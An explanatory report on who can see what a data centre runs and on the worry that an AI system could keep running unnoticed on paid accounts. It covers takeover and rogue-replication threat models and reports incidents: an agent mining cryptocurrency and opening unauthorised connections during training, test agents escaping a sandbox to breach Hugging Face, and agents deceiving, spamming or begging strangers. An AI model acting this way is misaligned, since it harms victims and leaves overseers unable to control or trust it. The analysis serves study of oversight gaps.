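# What data centres run: limited public scrutiny and AI systems that go unnoticed while bills are paid

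## Who owns, rents and uses a data centre, and what each can see

A data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. AI data centres hold chips designed for the repetitive arithmetic behind AI models. The largest known one is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computers draw 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites. For comparison, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives a forecast of about 11,000 megawatts for New York City's peak summer demand.

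A data centre is too big to hide, but outsiders have a much harder time learning who rents the computers inside or what those computers are doing. The company that runs the building often doesn't own the chips, and the company that owns the chips often isn't the one using them. This split matters to the worry that an AI system nobody is responsible for could keep running as long as someone, or the system itself, pays for it. Whether that could happen depends a good deal on who could notice the system.

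### One job in Abilene, Texas

The Stargate campus in Abilene is a useful example because a different company handles nearly every layer. Stargate is a $500 billion construction programme for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Suppose someone types a question into ChatGPT and OpenAI's software sends it to Abilene for an answer.

Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land under the computers. In March 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) described Lancium as owner and master developer of the campus, with one 200-megawatt substation finished and a 1-gigawatt substation under construction. Lancium provides only the land and power, according to Robb (2025), who interviewed its chief executive for *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. The local utility is AEP Texas, according to Baxtel's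 directory entry *Lancium*. Oracle (2025) describes a direct connection to the Texas grid, plus gas turbines on the site, in a fact sheet.

Crusoe, a data centre developer, leases land from Lancium and designs, builds and operates the halls. It raised the money with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. When Crusoe (2024) announced the venture, it described the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on the largest scale. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, pointed to earlier reports that the tenant was Oracle. Seven months later, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis still did not name the tenant in its announcement, *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), although OpenAI and Oracle had made Stargate public by then.

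Oracle owns the chips and rents out their computing power ("compute" for short), which makes it the compute provider and OpenAI its customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, estimates that all eight buildings are now operating, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100s (a common yardstick chip) and 824 megawatts reaching the computers. The person who typed the question is the end user, and almost certainly doesn't know that Abilene is involved.

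The original plan for Abilene would have put one more company between the site's owner and OpenAI. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle would have leased the site and sublet it to Microsoft, for OpenAI to use. Microsoft would have been a reseller, a company that rents computing power to rent it out again. Such chains are common. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is itself a tenant in some of its data centres, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes several hyperscalers as both competitors and customers.

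The project's name is also a poor guide to ownership. SoftBank, not Oracle, will own the hardware at two other Stargate sites. Beside the Abilene campus, Crusoe is building for Microsoft, which took over land once meant for an OpenAI expansion. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips there but gives the user as "Microsoft (likely)", so even researchers who track these sites professionally have to infer who will use one.

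### What each party can see

OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays rent on the buildings (under a 15-year lease, according to the research firm Sacra), and Crusoe pays Lancium for the land. Each company has a strong reason to know whether its own customer pays, but much less reason to know what that customer's customers do.

The compute provider's row below is based on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the best account of what a provider can observe. The paper draws on interviews with six providers and the privacy policies of several. The other rows are inferences from what each party supplies and charges for, so particular contracts will differ.

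| Party | Electricity | Chip use | Network traffic | Names and payments | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner and power supplier | Whole site | No | No | The building operator, or whoever holds the power contract | No |
| Building operator | Each building or hall | No | Cables and equipment, not contents | The tenant | No |
| Compute provider (here also the chip owner) | Each cluster | Hours rented; often how hard each chip works | Volume between machines | The customer's name, address, card details and login locations | Not ordinarily |
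| Reseller | No | Hours resold | Depends on its software | Its own customer | Not ordinarily |
| Customer | Rarely | Its own jobs | Its own jobs | Its own bill and its users' accounts | Yes |
| End user | No | No | Own connection only | Own subscription | Own questions and answers |

A cluster is a set of AI chips joined by fast links so that they can work on one job. The compute provider has a better view of how a cluster is used than any other outsider. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the identity information the provider holds, but can hardly alter its record of which machines they rented and for how long.

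The last column needs a qualification. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot, by design, keep or inspect a customer's code and data. Yet CoreWeave reserves the right in its terms of service to "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" when it reasonably believes it must, for example to answer a legal demand, investigate a breach of its terms or deal with a security problem. So a provider may have permission to look, at least where its systems make that possible, but it ordinarily has no reason to look at a job that runs smoothly on a paid account.

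The customer is therefore the only party in a position to know everything about the job. But the people who work there may not know it, because a large AI company runs a great many jobs at once and staff don't necessarily read the logs they have access to.

### Training, inference and agents

A workload is a job that a set of computers is running. The two basic kinds of AI workload are training and inference. Training makes or changes a model by showing it examples, or by scoring its attempts at tasks, and adjusting its internal numbers so that it does better. Inference is running a finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. A single training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while inference consists of many short requests that arrive whenever users send them.

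The same data centre can run different kinds of work. CoreWeave advertises that its customers can run training and inference on a single cluster and shift capacity between them. Crusoe (2025) said the Abilene campus had begun running early training and inference workloads, two categories that cover nearly everything anyone can do with an AI model.

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes an instruction, such as opening a web page, running a program or sending an email. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which writes the next instruction, until the task is finished or something stops the loop. All the work this creates for the AI chips is inference. The software that runs the loop can be on a cheap ordinary computer elsewhere, perhaps rented from a different company on a different account. Oracle could monitor every chip in Abilene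 and see only that a model was busy, not that it was halfway through a week-long task or whose task it was.

### What a paid bill shows

Small customers usually pay for the time they use. According to AWS's *How are Amazon EC2 instance-hours billed?*, Amazon's cloud business charges from the moment the customer launches a machine until the customer stops it. It bills most systems by the second, with a one-minute minimum. The price depends on the machine's size, operating system and region, not on what the machine is doing. The customer makes no long-term commitment and, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, has full control over when to start and stop the machine.

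Payment can require just as little human attention. Under its published terms, CoreWeave bills customers each month for the previous month's use. It automatically charges invoices under $20,000 to the customer's card, asks for a bank transfer within 15 days for larger ones, and may suspend the account if the customer doesn't pay. None of these steps requires a person to consider what the machines did that month.

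Big customers commit to multi-year contracts. CoreWeave's last about five years on average, and most are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had $60.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

A company can also lease the building and its power supply for decades. *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B* (Chen, 2026) reported such a deal in Kentucky between the AI company Anthropic and TeraWulf, a former bitcoin-mining business. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建*, gave the capacity as about 401 megawatts, so the lease works out at roughly $2.4 million per megawatt per year. In November 2026 Google agreed to use its credit to help TeraWulf borrow for the site, which TeraWulf will run and Anthropic will use.

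Finally, a company can own its cluster outright, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2. It still pays for electricity, but no outside compute provider bills it for chip time, so no outsider has even a basic record of who used how many chips for how long. Heim and colleagues argue that rules for compute providers should cover these owners too, so that an AI company can't avoid them by calling its use "internal".

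A metered bill shows how much hardware a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, the bill records 720,000 chip-hours. Anyone who knows the chip model can then work out the most computing the customer could have done, usually measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). But the customer could have used those chip-hours for one large training run, fifty small experiments or a month of answering users. The chips could also have sat idle, because AWS charges for a running machine whether or not it has any work. A payment under a take-or-pay contract or a long lease reveals even less, because it is due regardless of use.

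A paid bill proves that an account had money or credit behind it, but doesn't identify who decides what the machines do. The name on the account may be a reseller's, since CoreWeave's terms treat an authorised reseller as the customer. The employee who opened the account may have left. CoreWeave makes the customer "solely responsible" for everything that happens on the account, including the acts of contractors and end users. That settles who is to blame afterwards, but it doesn't mean anyone is monitoring the machines.

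### Where, who and what

Discussions of data centre secrecy tend to conflate three questions: where the computers are, who controls them, and what they are doing. At Abilene, the location was never in doubt. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a state building record, gives one hall's address, floor area (484,960 square feet), fit-out cost ($384 million) and code name, Project Plaid, but doesn't describe the work its computers would do. Company announcements and the trade press eventually established who controls the machines, though that doesn't always happen. For example, Crusoe and Lancium are planning another Texas campus, in Childress, for a technology company that BTW Media described in July 2026 only as unnamed. The public description of what the Abilene computers do is limited to "training and inference".

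None of this makes the work at Abilene unnoticed in the sense used here. A responsible person is a named human who knows that a system is running, can explain why, and can stop it. An unnoticed system is a running AI system that no responsible person knows about, or whose real activity that person does not know. Examples would be an agent that keeps running after its project has ended and its team has moved on, or an agent whose supervisor believes it is testing software when it is doing something else.

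A secret system differs from an unnoticed one because its owner knows about it. A company may train a model without telling the public, but its engineers know what they started and can shut it down. An idle system also differs, because a rented machine with no work to do only wastes money and electricity.

A compute provider can often use records of chip use to tell an idle machine from a busy one. These records can't separate a secret system from an unnoticed one, because both may keep the chips busy and the bills for both may be paid on time. They differ in whether a human knows about the system and can stop it, and someone has to ask to find that out.

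## The argument that an AI system could run unnoticed while its bills are paid

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system with no human in charge of it could keep running on a paid-up account. Their argument has four premises:

1. Hosts (compute providers) seldom ask what a paying customer runs.
2. An AI system can obtain money and an account, either directly or through people.
3. Its activity can pass for ordinary business.
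4. Nobody else is in a position to notice.

If all four hold, the system can keep running as long as the money lasts, and it can grow if it earns more than it spends. The argument applies whatever the system is trying to do. An agent that sends a weekly report to an inbox nobody reads could persist in much the same way as one hiding on purpose.

### Karnofsky's 2022 scenario

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes an early and dramatic version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks what would happen if AI systems turned against people, setting aside whether they ever would.

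He supposes that around 2036 a company builds an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10^30 FLOP, and running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The company could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each. The copies could then earn money to pay for more hardware and more copies.

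Most of this growth could happen openly, because people would find the copies useful and put them to work throughout the economy. Karnofsky suggests that the AI systems would mostly behave well while they waited for a chance to act together. Some might fake evidence of their activity so that a company's staff believed its servers were running profitable projects.

Karnofsky also considers a more cautious world, in which people run only a few human-level AIs. That would leave a lot of computing power for anyone able to pay for it. A single AI that got loose could make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and add servers until those allies were running a huge number of AIs. He writes that this might look to an observer like "a set of humans renting a bunch of servers" for quantitative finance (trading with mathematical models). Trading firms use a lot of computing power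 and keep their strategies secret, so neither would surprise the company hosting the servers.

Critics have objected to the scale of this scenario. At 2021 prices, 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Governments would probably be paying for a project of that size, and rival governments would be trying to copy or sabotage it. The copies would also be hard to put to work. A manager who received a million new office workers would need job descriptions and a hierarchy before the workers could do anything useful. Many of the copies' inventions would need factories, trials and regulatory approval before they earned any money. One critic who made these points still found an AI takeover plausible, and thought it didn't require hundreds of millions of copies.

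These objections weaken the claim about a huge population of AIs more than the claim about rented servers, because renting eight chips doesn't take a government's budget. But an AI system running on eight chips wouldn't defeat humanity, so someone can accept that an AI system could run unnoticed without accepting Karnofsky's conclusion. He himself calls the details "necessarily speculative".

### METR's 2024 analysis

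METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined a similar idea in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. It considered AI agents that operate outside human control, earn money, acquire computing power and copy themselves. The authors found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but they disagreed about how many agents there would be. METR nevertheless lowered the scenario's priority.

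Researchers argued in online debates that rogue AI agents should rank lower among AI risks. They said companies would be deliberately running millions of other AI systems, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research. A system with a company's chips and permissions could do serious damage even if it lacked the skill to survive alone. Rogue agents would also have to keep up with the leading AI companies while using far fewer chips. Others replied that rogue agents could still matter if governments ever wanted to slow AI development, because AI companies have employees, which makes them easier to find and regulate than rogue agents.

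METR wrote its analysis two years ago and had to reason about what agents might be able to do. People have since given agents bank cards and observed the results, so some of the premises are now easier to test.

### Do hosts ask what a customer runs?

Providers mostly don't ask questions about an ordinary account that pays on time. They could start asking more, and AI safety researchers have argued online about how much that would achieve. One side accepted that agents might get money through crime, which is hard to prevent, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. It also argued that a larger operation would be easier to detect and shut down.

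The other side pointed out that AI chips are spread around the world with no central record, and that many sellers ask for very little identification. One participant reported renting three machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, in the previous week without an identity check. Even if the United States and its allies became much stricter, other countries might not.

The two sides disagreed less than it seems. The people who doubted that controls would work still expected the world to keep rogue agents away from most of the chip supply, and they doubted that such agents could compete with legitimate companies. But they thought it would be hard to shut down every one. If both sides are right, better checks on customers could prevent an AI system from renting a huge cluster and still miss one using a few machines.

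### Can an AI system get money and an account?

AI agents can already pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026). *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever has the cryptographic key to a stablecoin wallet controls the money, so the wallet doesn't need a verified human owner. But sellers can refuse these payments. Daodu reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can pay this way.

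An ordinary bank account is harder to get, because an AI system isn't a legal person. Some companies now offer accounts that a business owns and its agents can use. Ant International, a payments company, introduced one in September 2026 that lets agents move money within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small business that an AI agent operates in public. A human opened its accounts, because an AI legally can't, and gave the agent a prepaid card.

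The law may become more accommodating to AI agents. In July 2026 Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of Norm Ai, an AI company, proposed a legal entity whose daily business an AI agent would run. Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that the entity could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each entity would have a single human or corporate member and would operate in a supervised trial scheme. That could make such an agent easier to trace than one with only a wallet, because investigators would have a registered name to start from. If the member is a company, however, they would still have to find the human behind it.

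AI agents have much more trouble earning money than spending it. In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments on AI agents, gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, a bank account, a payment card and a computer for 24 hours, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue, according to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The experiment lost $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

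The company then repeated the test with seven leading models. Each got $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and a way to take card payments, and was told to make as much money as it could. After 72 hours they had attracted 11 genuine visitors and no users. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned no revenue, not counting $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents had spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on purchases.

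Other reports from the same period are similar. Running Unattended had earned nothing by the end of its second day, which is no surprise, but another AI-run business mentioned in its log still showed $0 in revenue after about 200 days. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes agents that email strangers asking for $20 and warning that they face shutdown without it. Some pretend to be children. One agent reported no orders in 26 days.

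Part of the reason is that AI systems lack a legal identity, which Qu and colleagues list as a serious obstacle to using ordinary banks. One payments specialist received an email from a sender that claimed to be an AI agent trying to earn enough to keep running. The sender said it was struggling to get paid without a human identity. The specialist thought the agent was just bad at using financial services, and that a better model might not have the same trouble.

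Some systems have earned more. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which the BBC described as a crypto millionaire in a 2025 headline. Most projects of this kind depend on issuing a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose price rests on its popularity as a joke. Issuing one may produce a windfall, but it is a poor basis for a business.

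The failures in these experiments offer little reassurance, because few human businesses would make money in three days and AI companies have since released better models. The experiments do show how easily an agent can get an account with human help. In each one, people supplied the accounts and the starting money, and the agent could then spend the money without asking permission for each purchase.

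### Would anyone else notice?

A busy agent's activity looks like any other customer's inference to a compute provider. But almost every way the agent could make money involves dealing with people, whose complaints could draw attention to it.

The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test sent 2,797 emails in three days. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent so many that its email providers blocked it. It also billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them. Several told it to stop, and one started a public thread asking who else was getting the messages. The experimenters learned of the complaints, stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

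The agents that tried hardest to earn money also drew the most attention. Almost every agent spent most of its time in a sleep loop. One slept for more than 40 hours straight, which drew little attention but earned no money to pay its bills.

This is a problem for the argument, because passing for ordinary business gets harder as the business grows. Karnofsky offers trading as an exception, since a trader doesn't have to email hundreds of potential customers. But a trader needs an account with a broker or an exchange, and that company has its own reasons to ask who the customer is.

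Several other parties could notice part of what an agent does. Email and payment companies look for spam and fraud. If the agent uses a model over the internet, the model's provider handles every request. A finance department may question a charge. Some researchers have argued that intervening through the providers of the best models would be especially effective, because few companies have models that can manage long tasks. That approach helps less with models that anyone can download and run on rented chips, and those models keep improving.

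Noticing an agent's activity also doesn't reveal who is responsible for it. Once an email company has blocked a spammer, it has no particular need to discover whether a human was behind the account, let alone to find the computer running the agent and have someone turn it off. In the Bottleneck Labs test, the complaints reached people who were watching the agents and could stop them. An agent without a responsible person would have received the same complaints without anyone reading them.

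Qu and colleagues also say that control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That's probably true, but it's a weak claim. Bank supervision doesn't eliminate fraud either, and it's still worth having. How worried to be depends greatly on how many of these systems there are and how large they are.

### What it costs to keep running

A server usually holds eight H100 chips, and running them all year takes 8 × 24 × 365 = 70,080 chip-hours. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A year's rental would cost about $192,000 at the index price or $247,000 at the advertised price.

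Instead of renting whole chips, an agent can pay a model provider for each request, as the agents in the Bottleneck Labs test did. Inference for each agent cost an average of $400 over three days, or about $49,000 a year at the same rate. Smaller models cost less. Qu and colleagues mention one that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run. The last column below compares each cost with the $200 that the blog-writing agent reportedly earned in a week.

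| What is running | Cost per week | Cost per year | Share that $200 a week would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s at the advertised price | $4,740 | $247,000 | 4% |
| Eight H100s at the rental index price | $3,680 | $192,000 | 5% |
| One average agent in the seven-model test | $930 | $49,000 | 21% |
| A cheap model at $1 an hour | $170 | $8,800 | 119% |

The blogging agent would therefore have needed to earn about 18 times as much to pay for eight H100s at the index price. It could have paid for the cheap model if every week had gone as well as that one and it had no other expenses, but neither condition is likely. The income figure comes from a single social media post by the developer.

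Eight chips may not be enough. In the online debates about rogue agents, one researcher guessed that a leading model might need eight to twelve servers with eight H100s each, which would cost between $1.5 million and $2.3 million a year at October's index price.

Qu and colleagues express the break-even condition as follows:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

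All the terms cover the same period, such as a week. The sum includes failed attempts because an agent has to pay for those too. The authors accept that agents can't reliably meet this condition yet, which helps explain why no fully independent ones exist. They argue that an agent could still get by if it were profitable at one narrow task, or only some of the time. They expect falling prices to make that easier.

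But a system doesn't need any revenue if it starts with enough money. A million dollars would rent eight H100s for about five years at October's index price, whether or not the system did anything useful. A company's cloud budget could also keep a system running for as long as the company kept paying. The evidence on earnings is therefore very relevant to whether a system could fund itself, but barely relevant to whether it could survive on someone else's money.

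Each additional copy of an agent needs its own funding, so an agent that earns less than it costs to run only loses money faster by copying itself. Qu and colleagues add that copies would have to start up faster than people shut them down for their number to grow. Without copies, even a profitable agent depends on one host, which can turn it off however much money it has. The software in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) is meant to buy its own servers and multiply, but its developers ran it against a replica of the market before any full-scale live deployment.

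### Four ways it could happen

People who discuss this worry often have different situations in mind, and the premises don't matter equally in all of them.

| Case | Must the host fail to ask? | Must the system obtain money and an account? | Must it look ordinary? | Must everyone else fail to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner has forgotten it | Yes, if the owner rents the machine | No, the owner still pays | Only enough to avoid complaints | Yes, above all the owner's staff |
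| It started inside a company without permission | Hardly, since the company is a known customer or owns the chips | No, the company already pays | Yes, it must resemble the company's own work | Yes, above all the company's staff |
| A human fronts for it | Yes | Yes, but a person provides the account | Yes | Yes, and the human must misunderstand what it does |
| It funds itself | Yes | Yes, and it must keep earning | Yes, even while it deals with customers | Yes |

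The case of a forgotten system requires the fewest assumptions. Someone sets up an agent on a company account, then changes jobs, and the company keeps paying for it by card. The agent doesn't need to earn anything or deceive anyone. But it is unlikely to grow unless someone gave it permission to rent more machines, and it will stop when the card expires or a colleague questions the bill.

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for an AI system that starts running inside an AI company without permission. It doesn't need money, because the company has already paid for the chips. Its activity only has to blend in with the thousands of other jobs the company is running. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an account of METR's 2026 work, explains that an agent might start a rogue deployment simply to get more computing power for a difficult task, since training rewards models for aggressively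 pursuing solutions. Checks on outside customers would not prevent a rogue deployment.

When a person acts as a front for an AI system, whether the system is unnoticed depends on what that person knows. If they understand what it is doing and can turn it off, the system is secret rather than unnoticed, however bad their intentions. It is unnoticed if they believe they are renting servers for a trading firm while the machines do something else. An investigator could at least start by questioning the person named on the account.

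The argument for a self-funding system depends on every premise holding, including the premise that the system can earn money, for which the evidence is weakest. An agent that can earn enough to cover its own costs can probably earn more, and its developer would have a strong incentive to collect the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that give the developer a share of the money to appear before fully independent ones. If so, the first agents to cover their own costs will probably have human owners who check the balance regularly but look much less closely at how the agents earn it.

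## Computing that ran unnoticed, and what exposed it

Companies were losing track of computers long before they had AI agents, so the best figures on forgotten machines are for ordinary servers. More recent cases involve thieves using other people's cloud accounts, and AI agents doing things their operators never asked for. Most of these systems were discovered quickly, but often after they had already cost someone a lot of money.

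### Forgotten servers

In the 2010s Jonathan Koomey of Stanford University and Jon Taylor of the consultancy Anthesis studied what they called "comatose" or "zombie" servers, which used electricity but did no useful work. *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) counted a server as comatose only if it had shown no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months.

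Koomey and Taylor's data came from TSO Logic, a company whose software measures how much work servers do. The 2014 sample covered about 4,000 servers in five data centres, and 30% were comatose. Koomey writes in *Our latest research on comatose servers* that this was consistent with earlier estimates from the Uptime Institute and McKinsey. The following year's sample was about four times as large. Koomey and Taylor estimated that about a quarter of servers were comatose at companies that had done nothing about the problem. About 30% of virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) were also comatose.

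The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that up to 3.6 million of the 12 million servers in US businesses and organisations were unused. NRDC's *The Case of the Zombie Servers* explains that these machines stay on because no one knows they are unused, or because no one wants to risk switching them off. When staff know about a machine but can't tell what depends on it, leaving it running is the safer choice for them.

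Owners could fix the problem quickly once they had the numbers. At four of the original five sites, the comatose share of servers fell from 34% to 8% in a year, after TSO Logic's data showed managers how much money they were wasting. Managers had been paying the bills for those servers, but that hadn't led them to investigate.

This evidence is old and comes from a small sample, and Koomey and Taylor advise caution about the exact percentages. A comatose server runs nothing, so it isn't an example of a system running unnoticed. A forgotten machine that still emailed a report every week would have shown some activity, and the survey would have counted it as "idle" or "active". The survey shows how easily companies lose track of machines, but it can't show how many of the lost machines were still working.

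There doesn't seem to be a comparable public survey of AI chips. Owners have more reason to keep track of these chips, since renting one H100 for a year costs about $24,000 at October's index price. But a high price may help less than one would hope, since about 10% of the physical machines that hosted virtual ones were comatose, even though these hosts tend to cost much more than ordinary servers.

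### Stolen accounts and surprise bills

When criminals break into a cloud account, the owner unknowingly starts paying for the computing they run on it. Criminals have long used such accounts to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by doing large amounts of computation. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who instead used stolen credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude language models, and planned to sell the access to other criminals.

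Sysdig estimated that an attack like this could cost the victim over $46,000 a day if nobody discovered it. Within six months its estimate had passed $100,000 a day. Sysdig's annual threat report described an actual loss of $30,000 in three hours, a faster rate than either estimate.

Sysdig considers mining fairly easy to spot because it keeps processors busy. ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* explains that stolen use of a language model doesn't show up that way. The model runs on the provider's chips, so the victim's machines may look normal even though the bill doesn't.

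Several such bills became public in 2026. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. Thieves got hold of its access keys, the passwords that programs use, and ran up $14,000 of Claude use in a day. In February, a thief ran up $82,314 in 48 hours on a small software company's account with Google's Gemini models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The company usually spent $180 a month.

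Precautions didn't always help. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, used separate billing accounts, two-factor authentication and audit logs, and had set a budget of about $7. A forgotten key still left him with a bill of about $18,000 overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*.

Computing can go unnoticed partly because billing figures arrive late. Amazon's billing data can be up to 24 hours behind, and its budget alerts rely on the same data. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a Google customer whose family runs a tyre shop in Brazil wrote that the charges on the shop's $14,000 bill took 10 hours to appear. Amazon logs machine launches and model requests within minutes, but that only helps customers who have set up an alert on the log.

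Providers sometimes suspend projects themselves. On 28 April 2026 someone ran up about $6,000 of Gemini charges in 40 minutes on a small prototype project that had been idle since November. Google's automated systems suspended the project soon afterwards, according to its owner's forum post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*. The spike was easy to spot because the project's use had been at zero for days.

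These thefts lasted a day or two. The thieves were spending someone else's money and could lose access at any moment, so they had little reason to go slowly. Others have been more patient. Sysdig's annual report mentions a group called RUBYCARP that operated for a decade using its victims' computers, though that doesn't mean any single victim failed to notice for ten years.

These systems were secret rather than unnoticed, because the thieves knew what they were running. They are relevant here because the people paying for them didn't know about them. In the 2026 cases, the victims mostly found out within a couple of days, too late to save the money.

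### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

In May 2026 someone gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. The agent set up five large machines with 48 processors each, plus supporting services, then repeated its set-up instructions several times, which duplicated everything. InfoQ reports that, by the hobbyists' estimates, a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator noticed about a day later, when their card was charged $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the charge to $1,894.

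DN42's members had noticed the agent well before its operator noticed the bill. On 9 May the agent posted a request for help on the network's public site, calling itself a "friendly AI agent" and naming its user. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that members discussed it in their chat channel that morning. One thought it might be a scam, and others worried about what it would scan. They told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

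None of this stopped the agent. The hobbyists could talk to it but couldn't turn off its machines. The operator could have turned them off, but apparently wasn't following the conversation. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

A human had asked for that scan, but nobody asked ROME, an AI model developed at Alibaba, to mine cryptocurrency. Its developers were training it by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's own paper, says the first sign of trouble came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of forbidden network activity from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like mining.

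The team initially suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's logs and found that the agent itself was taking the actions that set off the alerts. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and its tasks required none of these actions.

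The mining took chips away from training and raised the team's costs, but the firewall detected it before anyone noticed a problem in the training results. The paper doesn't give the length of the mining or the number of chips involved, so it's impossible to tell how quickly the firewall detected it. The firewall could detect the mining only because the agent contacted other machines. If the agent had wasted the same chips on a pointless calculation that never left its server, there would have been no suspicious traffic.

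In the most serious case, in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI's technical report can be used to reconstruct who noticed what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team's observations didn't prompt a wider response |
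| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its security and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems | It contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
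| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged an intrusion by AI agents, but the company didn't know whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it still didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

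Three days later, the two companies worked out what had happened. OpenAI's investigators had found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This fairly describes the alert on 19 July but omits how late it came. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then. OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible nine days after their first successful attack on Hugging Face's production systems, and about eight weeks after its team first saw agents misbehaving.

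OpenAI was paying for the test, and the people in charge knew it was running, but they didn't know what the agents were doing, so the system counts as unnoticed in the sense used here. The missed warnings are more worrying than a lack of warnings would have been. Staff looked into the June alert, correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided they didn't need to stop it. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so it's hard to tell when the agents have gone too far.

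OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

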